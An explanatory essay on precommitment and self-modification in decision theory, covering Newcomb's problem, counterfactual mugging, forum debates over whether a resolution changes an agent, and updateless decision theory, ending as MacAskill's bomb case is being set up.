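# Does self-modification mean anything if the same decision could be worked out later?

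## The question and the two problems that raise it

Precommitment, in decision theory and game theory, means fixing a later choice before the situation that calls for it arises. Familiar examples rely on an outward arrangement, such as a bond that a builder forfeits if he finishes late, or a loan contract that a court will enforce. Such an arrangement, called a commitment device, removes a later option or penalizes it, and nobody doubts that it has an effect. People disagree about whether an agent (a person, a firm, a program, anything that makes choices) can precommit by thought alone, and about what has changed in the agent if it does.

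Suppose a nurse hears on Monday that a colleague may ask her on Tuesday to swap shifts. She decides to say no, but she tells nobody, writes nothing down and does nothing that would stop her from saying yes. On Tuesday the colleague asks, and she says no. She knows the same facts and wants the same things as she did on Monday, so she could have worked out the same answer on Tuesday without having thought about it before. The question is whether Monday's decision changed her, so that she was already someone who would refuse when the colleague asked, or only moved a few minutes of thinking from Tuesday to Monday.

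A decision like hers, about a later choice and with no outward arrangement to back it up, is a resolution. A self-modification is an event in an agent that changes what the agent will do in some later situation. A program modifies itself, for example, when it rewrites its own code so that it will refuse a request it would otherwise have granted. The dispute is over whether the nurse modified herself on Monday. DiGiovanni, who argues against the idea that a rational agent must stay consistent with its earlier plans, holds that one of two things is usually true of an intention. Either nothing relevant changes in what the agent knows between forming the intention and acting on it, or the intention is itself a decision that determines the behaviour, which leaves the later self nothing to decide. The nurse's decision on Monday seems to make no difference if nothing changes, and her decision on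 Tuesday seems to make none if the intention already determines what she does.

The choice of description hardly matters in the shift example, since the colleague hears the same answer either way. It matters more when somebody acts on a forecast of the agent's choice before the agent makes it, or when the agent learns something in the meantime that makes the planned choice look bad. Newcomb's problem involves a forecast, and counterfactual mugging involves both a forecast and unwelcome news.

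Both problems are easier to understand in terms of a policy, a complete rule for what the agent does in each situation it might observe. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a policy as a map from observations to actions. The nurse's policy might be to refuse a swap into a night shift and accept a swap into a morning one. It is important that the policy covers even requests that never come.

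### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

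| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick restated the two rival arguments in a letter that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in *Scientific American*. One argument uses expected utility, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by probability. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, a one-boxer can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and a two-boxer 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Many of the readers who wrote in worked out that any accuracy above 0.5005 favours taking one box. The opposing argument starts from the fact that the money is either already in the opaque box or not. Either way, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, as each column of the table shows.

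Two standard theories of rational choice disagree here. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The forecast has already been made and nothing the agent does now can put money in a box, so it takes both boxes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the money is inside, so the agent takes only that box. One-boxers point out that they end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists reply that the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality.

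Of the first 148 readers whose letters Nozick counted, 89 would take one box and 37 both; the rest proposed ways of cheating or rejected the set-up. Some of the letters bear directly on resolutions. Their writers said their choice would depend on when the predictor made its forecast. If it did so after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try hard to decide on one box, so that the predictor would have this decision among its data. If it had made its forecast before they heard of the problem, they would take both, since deliberating could not affect the forecast. A few also hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both, and Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor.

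Those letter-writers treated an early decision as an event with effects of its own, because a predictor could detect it. The camps can agree on this. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit itself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. He means commitment in the strong sense that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne call "binding", where the agent turns its future self into an automaton that carries out the plan and makes no decision of its own. A causal decision theorist can also accept something weaker. On one view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though the act of one-boxing remains irrational when the moment comes. The camps disagree about what an agent should do if it did nothing beforehand and now stands in front of the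 boxes.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the agent has no chance to prepare. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You had not heard of the game before the toss. Omega will not return, and nothing else depends on your answer.

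Before the toss the two policies compare as follows.

| | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the coin is tossed, paying is much better than refusing. After it has landed tails, refusing is better, because paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing.

The reversal comes entirely from a change in *q*, the probability that the agent gives to heads. The policy of paying is worth 10,000*q* − 100(1 − *q*) dollars, which is positive whenever *q* is greater than 1/101 (just under one per cent). Before the toss, *q* is one half. When the agent learns that the coin landed tails, *q* falls to zero and the value of the policy falls to −$100. The agent wants money as much as it did before, and it has made no mistake in reasoning at either time.

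An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it held before learning which situation it is in. An updateful agent chooses by the probabilities it holds after learning this, while an updateless agent chooses by its prior, as though selecting the response in advance. In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent picks the response that its prior rates best for the situation it now observes. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay Omega, and a UDT agent pays. The CDT agent refuses because handing over $100 has no causal influence on a coin that has already landed. The EDT agent refuses because it has seen the result, so paying would give it no further evidence about the coin.

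So CDT and EDT, which disagree about Newcomb's problem, agree here. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, therefore treat the choice between causes and evidence as separate from the choice between updateful and updateless reasoning. They illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million if and only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing it full. CDT and EDT agents who see the full box take both boxes to get the extra thousand, while agents following updateless versions of these theories take only the full box. Many people share the updateless intuition without holding a theory about it. Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class followed EDT, and that many of them agreed, after some discussion, that their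 reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes.

The figure of $4,950 depends on the prior, and readers of Nesov's post soon considered other priors. One of them invented No-mega, an equally honest being that pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. As a policy, paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars and refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about one third. Another reader replied that once Omega has appeared, its existence is close to certain, while No-mega is still hypothetical. That reply relies on what the agent has learned, and how much of this an updateless agent may use is a separate problem.

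The same structure can arise without a supernatural visitor, as in a card game that *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card at random, High or Low, and may reveal it. If the card is low, she may see no reason to hide it. But if she always shows her low cards, an onlooker can infer that any card she hides is high. To keep her high cards secret, she must also hide low cards, even though hiding a low card does her no good when considered by itself.

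### Binding oneself beforehand, or paying when asked

People speak of precommitting because of the gap between $4,950 and −$100. An agent that knew of Omega's game in advance would want to pay on tails, but would expect to stop wanting to once the coin landed tails. Nesov mentions the obvious remedy, a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega. On tails, the agent would then choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so it would pay even if it considered only the outcomes still open to it. But the agent in Nesov's story learns of the game only after the toss, so it has no contract, and only what he calls "your ritual of cognition" protects its $100 from Omega.

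The same gap appears when the attractive policy is to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that will cost a wealthy trading program $150 million unless the program sends $100 million to have it stopped. The virus would hurt the blackmailer just as badly, so he releases it only if studying the program's source code makes him confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, a program that follows CDT pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. Beforehand, CDT recommends refusing, and even spending money on a way to precommit to refusal.

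Others reply that no such means is necessary, because the agent can ask what it would have wanted to bind itself to, and do that. MacDermott and colleagues make the point with the transparent boxes. A CDT or EDT agent can expect $11,000 from that game. If it could bind itself in advance to take one box on seeing the million, its expectation would rise to $990,010, so either kind of agent would accept the chance. But an agent that never had the chance, and acts as it would ideally have bound itself to act, achieves the same outcomes, because the predictor responds only to its forecast of the agent's behaviour, however that behaviour came about. One of the commenters on Nesov's post said more bluntly that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when asked, you should pay when you are asked. On this view, what the nurse did on Monday was unnecessary, and so is any resolution about Omega.

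A second commenter was not persuaded by that reply. He objected that the coin had already put him on the losing side and that paying now would not raise his chance of getting $10,000. DiGiovanni makes a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem, saying he sees no independent reason to judge whether an agent has "won" from any standpoint except the one it occupies when it chooses. If an agent wants the $4,950 before the toss but will reason this way on tails, it needs something that will make it act on its earlier preference after the toss. Without a contract to sign, it can only resolve to pay, and that resolution is worth the $4,950 only if making it changes what the agent will do on tails.

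## What changes in an agent that only makes up its mind

In 2010 a handful of commenters on LessWrong, an online forum, argued about whether making a resolution can change an agent. They were discussing *The Blackmail Equation*, a post by Stuart Armstrong about a baron who threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him, although the scandal would hurt him as badly as her. Armstrong describes the baron's options as tactics. Each tactic is a small policy, with one response for if the countess pays and one for if she does not. The baron can reveal the affair or stay silent in either case, so he has four tactics. Blackmail is the one in which he stays silent if she pays and reveals the affair if she does not. The threat works only if the baron can precommit to this tactic and the countess finds his precommitment plausible.

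The commenter FAWS asked what would stop the countess from having precommitted never to respond to blackmail. Another replied that whoever precommits first wins. The argument that followed was about whether anyone can precommit at a particular moment, and therefore before someone else.

### A strategy that was there all along

One sceptical commenter replied that there is no "first". The sceptic treated both players as programs, whose source code already settles what they will do in every situation. The players can only carry it out. On this view, precommitting "as a modification, is bogus". The countess can discover her strategy, perhaps by working out which one would win, and signal it to the baron. According to the sceptic, making a precommitment can mean nothing more than this.

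The sceptic appealed to counterfactual mugging, in which the agent has made no explicit decision in advance, and thought that the agent should still pay. If so, its willingness to pay must be a "passive" property of its strategy, and it hardly matters whether the agent ever made a decision.

FAWS answered that by precommitting he meant deciding, in a way that will stick, not to change one's mind later. He did not mean signalling, since he had first thought about precommitment in connection with time travel, where pretending to be committed would achieve nothing. He agreed that the result is a fact about one's strategy, but said the strategy was not his until he made the decision. For example, when he read about counterfactual mugging, he considered himself already committed to paying. A couple of years earlier, before he had thought about time travel, he would not have considered himself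 committed, and would have refused if forced to answer on the spot.

The sceptic then asked whether it would matter if Omega had tossed the coin a thousand years ago, long before FAWS changed his mind. FAWS said it would not, because only the time at which he learned of the mugging mattered. This concedes that a commitment does not have to precede the toss to be effective. FAWS also accepted that an agent might come into existence already precommitted, and that a fully general precommitment, whose timing is irrelevant, cannot be distinguished from a strategy. He kept the word "precommitment" mainly for specific resolutions, such as to take one box in Newcomb's problem, which a person can make only after anticipating the problem. He thought these useful to human beings for their psychological effect. The sceptic replied that if all rational choice consists of implicit precommitments, the word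 no longer means much.

If a program's code settles everything it does, it is hard to see what deciding is for. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) addresses this puzzle by modeling Newcomb's problem as two short programs. The first, `agent`, returns 1 for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both. The second, `world`, fills the boxes according to what `agent` returns and then computes the payoff. Neither program takes any input, so pasting the text of `agent` into `world` wherever its name appears would produce a single calculation with a single answer.

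The agent still has something to do, because it does not know which number it will return and normally cannot prove it beforehand. It can make either "`agent` returns 1" or "`agent` returns 2" true by returning that number. It may also be able to prove that `world` yields 1,000,000 if `agent` returns 1, and 1,000 if `agent` returns 2. So it returns 1, and `world` yields 1,000,000. The code fixed this result from the start, but only through the agent's reasoning. A program that skipped the reasoning because its answer was already fixed would be a different program, and might well return 2.

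On this account, to decide is to run one's program. A program can run without any change to its code, so the sceptic is right that an ordinary decision modifies nothing. This leaves open whether something other than an ordinary decision could modify the agent.

### An agent that rewrites itself

A third commenter objected that a program can change its own source code by editing the text, recompiling it, and then loading and running the new version. The sceptic suggested considering instead the program initially written on the tape of a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads its program from a tape. The third commenter answered that such a program can operate a device that alters the tape, after which the original program is no longer running. A baron consists of quarks, which ordinary physical processes can move. He could turn himself into a different agent, one who carries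 out his threats, and could even destroy every copy of his original code.

The sceptic did not deny that the baron could do this, but thought the new code was interesting only as evidence about the old code, which describes the baron's strategy. Even a baron who destroyed every copy of the old code might leave traces of it, because the laws of physics may prevent two different pasts from leading to exactly the same present, even if nobody can reconstruct the past in practice.

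The third commenter's account of the game gives the sceptic some support. This commenter said that a wise countess would not pay a baron who had rewritten himself to blackmail her, and that the baron, knowing this, would choose to leave his code alone. In this account, the countess's policy influences the baron while he is still considering the edit, so she needs to understand his original code. The third commenter still insisted that the baron has a choice, because nothing in physics prevents the edit.

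Part of the dispute was resolved when FAWS described a strategy that would require him to give up his life in certain circumstances. If those circumstances arose while he was still considering the strategy, he would lose his nerve. If they arose five minutes later, after he had committed himself, he hopes he would go through with it. The sceptic then understood FAWS to mean that he runs one algorithm at 10 a.m., makes a decision at 10:30, and runs a different algorithm at 11. The sceptic had thought he meant that before 10:30 there was no fact about what he would be running at 11, and that his decision created this fact.

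FAWS never claimed that self-modification changes a fact. What the agent runs at 10 and what he runs at 11 are separate facts, and neither changes. The agent changes, in the ordinary way things change over time. FAWS compared this to taking a book from the bookcase and putting it on his desk. He has changed where the book is, even though there was always a fact about where it would be two minutes later. The comparison shows a weakness in the sceptic's opening argument, because if the permanence of facts meant that nobody can modify himself, it would also mean that nobody can move a book.

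The sceptic and FAWS agreed that they had cleared up this misunderstanding, but the sceptic added that their original disagreement, about whether anyone can be "first", remained. The third commenter thought the two sides still disagreed about a fundamental fact, but granted that both would probably predict the same outcomes when particular agents met. The sceptic thought they disagreed only about relevance.

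If the predictions do agree, it is still an open question whether an agent's original code or its current code matters. The answer seems to depend on what the other player can find out. If a countess has read the baron's original code and can follow it through every later edit, she learns nothing more by inspecting the latest version. If she meets him today and can examine only his present code, she has to rely on that, and it is enough to predict his next move.

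### A test for self-modification

To see what an event changed in an agent, it is better to compare the agent at a later time with how it would have been at that same time without the event. Comparing what the agent would do at 10 with what it would do at 11, as in FAWS's example, can mislead. A ticket machine that charges $3 before six o'clock and $2 afterwards behaves differently at five and at seven, though nothing has happened to it in between.

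The comparison uses two lists of what the agent would do in every situation it might later face, one with the event and one with the event removed and everything else running as before. The event was a self-modification if the agent's action differs in at least one situation, and otherwise it was not.

The description of each situation has to include what the agent has observed. Another commenter remarked that the baron's source code changes in some sense whenever he learns anything, because a brain has no sharp boundary between program and data. By that standard, a person would modify himself by reading a newspaper. If the situations include observations, news moves the agent to a different row of the table but doesn't change the table. An updateful agent that would accept Omega's game before the toss and refuse to pay after tails has the same table throughout, and the coin only determines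 which row applies.

Rows that are never used can still affect what the agent receives. In counterfactual mugging, an event that changes only the row for tails could earn the agent $10,000 if the coin lands heads, even though Omega then never asks it for anything.

The test separates three events that people easily confuse:

- **A behaviour-changing edit** alters what the agent does in at least one later situation. By the definition used here, it is the only one of the three that is a self-modification.
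- **An idle edit** alters the agent's code or internal arrangement but leaves every action as it was. A programmer who tidies up a program without changing its results makes an idle edit.
- **An early computation** gives the agent an answer now that it would have reached anyway when the situation arrived.

A small program in the style of the examples in *Controlling Constant Programs* shows the difference. It decides whether to pay Omega, and `q` is again the probability of heads.

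```
def respond(q):
    if 10000*q - 100*(1 - q) > 0:
        return "pay"
    return "refuse"
```

Suppose Omega could either offer the program the game before the toss, when `q` is 0.5, or ask it for $100 after the coin has landed tails, when `q` is 0. In the first case, "pay" means agreeing to a binding contract to hand over $100 on tails. The table gives the program's answers on Tuesday after various events on Monday.

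| Event on Monday | Offer before the toss | Request after tails | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | pay | refuse | none |
| The program rewrites `respond` to use 0.5 in place of `q` | pay | pay | behaviour-changing edit |
| The program rewrites the condition as `q > 1/101` | pay | refuse | idle edit |
| The program works out `respond(0)` and stores "refuse" for use after tails | pay | refuse | early computation |

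The idle edit only rearranges the old condition, so the new one gives the same result for every value of `q`. Someone looking only at the code would see two rewrites and might count both as self-modifications.

A resolution to pay is harder to classify. Suppose that on Monday the program works out `respond(0.5)`, gets "pay", and stores this as its answer to a request after tails. On Tuesday the coin has landed tails and Omega asks for the money. If the program recalculates instead of using the stored answer, it refuses, and storing the answer made no difference. If its code has always contained an instruction to return a stored answer when there is one, it pays. It would have refused without the stored answer, so storing it was a self-modification, even though the code didn't change.

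A program written from the start to use 0.5 in place of `q` would pay on Tuesday with or without a stored answer, so storing "pay" on Monday is only an early computation. The same event can therefore be a self-modification in one agent and an early computation in another. To tell which it is, one has to know not only what happened on Monday but also what the agent would have worked out on Tuesday, and whether it would have given Monday's answer any weight.

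The two sides in the comments on *The Blackmail Equation* seem to have had different events in mind. The commenter who spoke of program and data took precommitment to mean learning with certainty that one's own code will do a particular thing. Nobody knows all the outputs of his own code at once, so the baron has to calculate what he would do, partly by simulating himself, before he can precommit in that sense. This is an early computation, and so is what the sceptic called "discovering" a strategy. FAWS's decision at 10:30 was an edit that changed his behaviour, because without it he would have lost his nerve at 11 as well.

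FAWS's change of mind about Omega is a less clear case. He said he could not tell what he would have answered, before his thoughts about time travel, if he had been given unlimited time to think. If long reflection would have led him to pay, those thoughts spared him the reflection; otherwise, they turned him from someone who refuses into someone who pays. Either way, they changed what he would do if forced to answer on the spot, since he would previously have refused. Whether an early computation changes anything can therefore depend on how much time the agent will have to think.

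### Where the agent ends

Before drawing up a table of an agent's actions, one must decide what belongs to the agent. Two people arguing about causal decision theory (CDT) on the same forum ran into this difficulty when they tried to define self-modification. One claimed that an ideal CDT agent that expects to face only "action-determined" problems will never choose to modify itself. In such a problem, the agent has a list of choices, each choice leads to certain outcomes with certain probabilities, and each outcome has a fixed value. Nothing about the agent except its choice affects what it gets.

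Someone questioning the claim proposed a counterexample. An agent in North America wants to deal with events in China, but its responses arrive late. It could do better by building a copy of itself and sending it to China. He asked whether this was self-modification. The claim's defender replied that building an identical agent did not count, or counted only in an empty sense, and that building a cruder version was just another choice in an action-determined problem.

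The objector then changed the story so that the agent in North America can only press a button that destroys it and starts a ready-made agent in China. The new agent may pursue a somewhat different goal, since it has to act on what it can find out in China. If the original agent's position is bad enough and the substitute is good enough, a rational agent presses the button. The objector called this self-modification and concluded that the claim was false as stated.

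The defender answered that one can describe the case in two ways. In the first, creating the agent in China is an option like any other, and whatever that agent does is a consequence that its maker foresaw. The problem is then action-determined, but nothing has modified itself. In the second, the agent in China counts as a second agent. Creating it is then self-modification, but the problem is no longer action-determined, because the outcome also depends on that agent's choices. The claim holds under both descriptions, but only because the choice of description determines what counts as self-modification. The defender conceded that self-modification had no strict definition.

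The test has the same ambiguity. Suppose an emergency occurs in China at noon. If the agent is only the machine in North America, it does the same thing at noon whether or not it has built a copy, so building the copy was not a self-modification. On this view the copy is a product, like the toaster in the objector's comparison. But if the agent is everything that carries out its plans, wherever that is, it responds at once with the copy and late without it. The copy therefore changes the entry in the table, so building it was a self-modification.

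Neither participant found a general rule for where self-modification begins. The defender suggested that it begins where the new agent is better at achieving goals than the old one, which would make the cruder substitute in China a mere product even when it replaces its maker entirely. He also described a model in which the term is exact. Before a problem begins, someone offers the agent a chance to have another agent face it instead. The agent modifies itself on that problem if it would accept at least one substitute. The definition works because the model specifies in advance which agents there are and when one replaces another. The objector wanted to drop the term outside such models, since the world does not come divided up that way. The defender replied that hardly any word outside fundamental physics has a strict definition, and that someone who builds a machine to make paperclips has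 good reason to care whether it will turn itself into a staple maker.

The boundary between an agent and its surroundings matters even for the small program that pays or refuses. Suppose the program writes "pay" to a file on another computer on Monday and consults that file on Tuesday. If the file is part of the agent, writing it changed the agent's response to a request after tails. If the file is part of the surroundings, the program observes its contents, and the table has always had separate rows for a request with "pay" in the file and a request with the file empty. Writing the file on Monday then only determined which row would apply. What happens on either computer is the same under both descriptions. The sceptic extends the second description by including the agent's whole history, with all its past decisions and edits, in each row, so that no event can ever alter the table.

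One can avoid this result by fixing the agent's boundary before applying the test and keeping to it. The usual boundary for a person is clear enough. It includes the nurse's memory of the decision she made on Monday, but not a note she leaves with a receptionist. Whether she modified herself on Monday then depends on what she would have told her colleague on Tuesday if she had never considered the matter before.

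## How to derive the decision when the situation arrives

A nurse who didn't think about shift swaps on Monday can still ask on Tuesday what she would have decided if she had. If she gets the answer right, deciding on Monday would only have saved her time. Updateless decision theory (UDT) turns her question into a general method. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives an informal description in which the agent asks which action it would have wanted to commit to, had it considered that it might end up in its present situation. The paper adds that such an agent should, at least intuitively, not need commitments.

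The method has four steps.

1. Note the situation, including everything the agent now observes and remembers.
2. Go back to the prior.
3. Take each available response in turn. Suppose that the agent would give it whenever this situation arose, and average the payoffs over everything that could have happened according to the prior, including cases in which the situation never arises.
4. Give the response with the highest average.

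In the second step, the agent still uses what it has observed, because the observation tells it which entry of the policy it is filling in. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, raised the worry that this kind of reasoning ignores evidence. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill argued that, judged by the old expectations, avocado is absurdly still the better choice. Demski replied that the prior has to be used to rate whole policies, and that "eat whichever I turn out to like" beats "eat avocado regardless" even by the old expectations.

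Often the method gives the same answer as ordinary updating. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that introduced the method, includes an example with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. That gives 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn, the same probabilities the agent would reach by updating on each draw.

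A little algebra shows when the two methods differ. If *P* is the prior probability that the situation arises, the average for a response is

*P* × (average payoff if the situation arises) + (1 − *P*) × (average payoff if it does not).

Usually the response doesn't affect *P* or the payoff the agent would get if the situation didn't arise. The second term is then the same for every response, so the agent picks whatever works best in the situation it sees. In counterfactual mugging the second term varies, because Omega's payout on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

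### The rule in two versions

Dai published his post in August 2009, five months after Nesov described counterfactual mugging. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, he did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". His original rule is now known as UDT 1.0, and in 2010 he proposed a correction, UDT 1.1. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, slightly simplified, the rules are:

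```
UDT 1.0:   π*(o) = argmax over a in A(o) of  E_p( u | π*(o) = a )

UDT 1.1:   π*    = argmax over π in Π    of  E_p( u | π* = π )
```

Here *o* is the situation the agent observes, including its memories. A(*o*) is the set of actions available in that situation, and *a* is one of those actions. Π is the set of all policies, and π is one of them. π\* is the agent's own policy, so π\*(*o*) is its response to *o*. Utility, *u*, is the value of the outcome to the agent. E_p is an average weighted by the prior *p*, assuming whatever is written after the vertical bar. "Argmax" means the option that maximizes the quantity after it.

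UDT 1.0 picks one action for the present situation, while UDT 1.1 picks a complete policy and the agent takes the action it specifies for that situation. Both use the original probabilities *p* and never update them.

Each rule looks circular because the symbol π\* appears on both sides. After the bar, π\* is the agent's own name for its policy, so "π\*(*o*) = *a*" means something like "I do *a*". An agent that doesn't yet know what it will do can suppose this without contradicting itself. Demski and colleagues note that a program can handle the circularity with the technique used to write quines, programs that reproduce their own text.

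The supposition also conceals the hardest part of the calculation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, brings it into view by writing the value of giving output *Y* to input *X* as

EU(*Y*) = the sum, over all histories *E*, of M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × U(*E*).

A history *E* is a complete record of how the world, or several possible worlds, might run. U(*E*) is its utility, and M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that events would follow that history if the agent answered input *X* with output *Y*. McAllister's version of UDT 1.1 replaces the pair *X* and *Y* with a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition", and he left open the problem of how an agent should arrive at it. M includes the agent's opinion about how closely Omega's forecast follows the agent's behaviour.

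### Working it out in front of Omega

Suppose Omega tells an agent that the coin landed tails and asks for $100. The agent has never heard of the game. It notes the situation, then goes back to its prior, which gives heads a probability of one half. Under that prior, paying in this situation yields an average of $4,950 and refusing yields zero, so the agent pays.

An agent deciding before the toss whether to sign a binding contract would compare the same two policies with the same probabilities, so it would reach the same answer. By the time of the later calculation, the agent knows the coin landed tails, but it does not use that fact in the calculation. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes a heads-universe and a tails-universe that have equal weight and both depend on the agent's decision. The weights stay equal when the agent learns it is in the tails-universe. The later calculation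 can fail to match the contract only if the agent has lost its old probabilities, now wants something different, or cannot finish in time.

Dai wrote the game as a short program in which the agent starts with $100 (the sides of his coin are the other way round). An agent that pays ends up with nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses keeps its $100 either way, so the difference is again $4,950. Dai did not assume a perfect Omega, so the agent has to inspect the part of the program that makes the forecast and estimate how much its own answer affects the result. If paying adds *d* to the probability that Omega forecasts payment, the agent gains 0.5 × $10,000 × *d* on average and gives up 0.5 × $100. Paying is better when *d* is above 0.01, so the agent would pay even a rather poor forecaster.

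A CDT agent can do the same arithmetic, but it still refuses to pay because it chooses by its present probabilities. Deriving the decision replaces a commitment only if the agent acts on the result. If such an agent resolved on Monday to pay Omega, it would just be computing its decision early, whereas a CDT agent that made the same resolution and kept it would have modified itself.

### A coin that landed a thousand years ago

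In the argument over *The Blackmail Equation*, FAWS agreed that it would make no difference if Omega had tossed the coin a thousand years ago. Neither the agent nor anyone who could have designed it would have been alive before the toss, so nobody could have committed it to anything by then. An agent that derived its decision later would therefore not be recovering an earlier commitment.

The calculation still comes out the same, since neither rule contains a date. The probability of one half describes what the agent knew. If a coin was tossed long ago and the agent has heard nothing about the result, it gives heads one half, just as it would if the coin were still in the air. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* explains the 0.5 from the point of view of somebody who is just hearing about the problem. Omega's forecast also works as before. If the coin had landed heads, Omega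 would have worked out what this agent does when it hears of tails, and it doesn't matter when the agent came to be that way.

Even an ordinary contract can look attractive to an agent long after the coin toss, provided the agent doesn't yet know the result. Suppose the agent hears about the game at noon and the result at one o'clock. At half past twelve, ten centuries after the toss, it can still sign a contract to pay on tails, which it values at $4,950. If it hears about the game and the result at the same time, it has no time to sign anything. It can still work out what it would have signed, because it knows what it would have believed a moment earlier.

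A comment under Dai's post suggests imagining that the agent's creator had unlimited time and computing power and wrote a table with the best output for every input the agent might ever receive. The agent should return the output that table would list for its present input. Nobody has to write the table, and the agent needs only one entry. A creator who lived long after the toss, but did not know how the coin had landed, would still put "pay" next to Omega's request. But the answer depends on what the creator is assumed not to know, and how far back to set the prior is a separate problem.

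### Two presses and a lost memory

Version 1.0 does not always find the policy that an agent would have committed to. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which an agent presses either a red or a green button on two occasions. The experimenter explains in advance that the agent will receive $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. After the first press, the experimenter erases the agent's memory of the press but not of the explanation, and tells the agent that it is now choosing for the second time.

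Pressing green twice is best. But a UDT 1.0 agent at the second press considers only its response to "this is the second time", so it needs a probability *r* that it presses red the first time. If its present choice gives it no evidence about the first, pressing red is worth 5*r* dollars on average and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *r*). Red is therefore better when *r* is above 2/3. If *r* is 0.8, red is worth $4 and green $2.

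The agent's arithmetic is correct, but *r* is a belief about its own behaviour. If it holds the same pessimistic belief on both occasions, it presses red twice, the belief turns out to be accurate, and it leaves with $5. The agent would do better if the experimenter did not tell it which press this was. Both occasions would then look alike, so a single response would cover them, and UDT 1.0 would compare $10 with $5 and choose green.

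An agent that could commit to green by taping over the red button before the first press would double its money. A resolution alone may be enough. Suppose that, after hearing the explanation, the agent resolves to press green both times, and the experimenter also leaves that memory intact. At each press, the agent remembers the resolution and knows that it does so at the other press too. If this brings *r* below 2/3, it presses green. It would have pressed red without the resolution, so in that case the resolution was a self-modification.

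Dai's correction removes the need for it. UDT 1.1 rates the four possible policies as wholes.

| Response to the first occasion | Response to the second occasion | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | $10 |
| Red | Red | $5 |
| Green | Red | $0 |
| Red | Green | $0 |

The agent picks the top row and presses green whenever it is asked. The probability *r* no longer appears in the calculation, because every row already states what the agent does on the other occasion. As McAllister points out, this calculation does not depend on the input. An agent that remembers which policy came out best never needs to calculate expected utilities again, and one that has forgotten can repeat the calculation at the second press and get the same result. A UDT 1.1 agent that resolves in advance to press green is therefore only doing the calculation early.

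That holds as long as there is a single best policy. Suppose the experimenter pays $10 for pressing two different colours and nothing otherwise. "Green, then red" and "red, then green" are equally good. A program that always goes through the policies in the same order will settle on the same one each time and collect the money. A person who breaks ties on a whim may settle on "green, then red" at the first press and "red, then green" at the second, so she presses green twice and gets nothing. Choosing one of the two policies beforehand would help her if she remembered her choice.

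The correction also makes the calculation much longer. Two choices between two buttons allow four policies, and twenty allow more than a million. Demski and colleagues consider it infeasible to build powerful agents that select every response in one big computation, so they are still interested in version 1.0.

### A bomb in the left-hand box

People sometimes shorten this to the advice that if you wish you had committed to doing something, you should do it. In the cases so far, an agent who follows this advice risks at most $100. MacAskill devised a case in which following it kills the agent. He meant it as an objection to functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT developed by Yudkowsky and Soares. Demski thinks UDT illustrates the disputed points more clearly, and the two theories recommend the same choice in this case.

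You face two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she expected you to take Right, and otherwise left it empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

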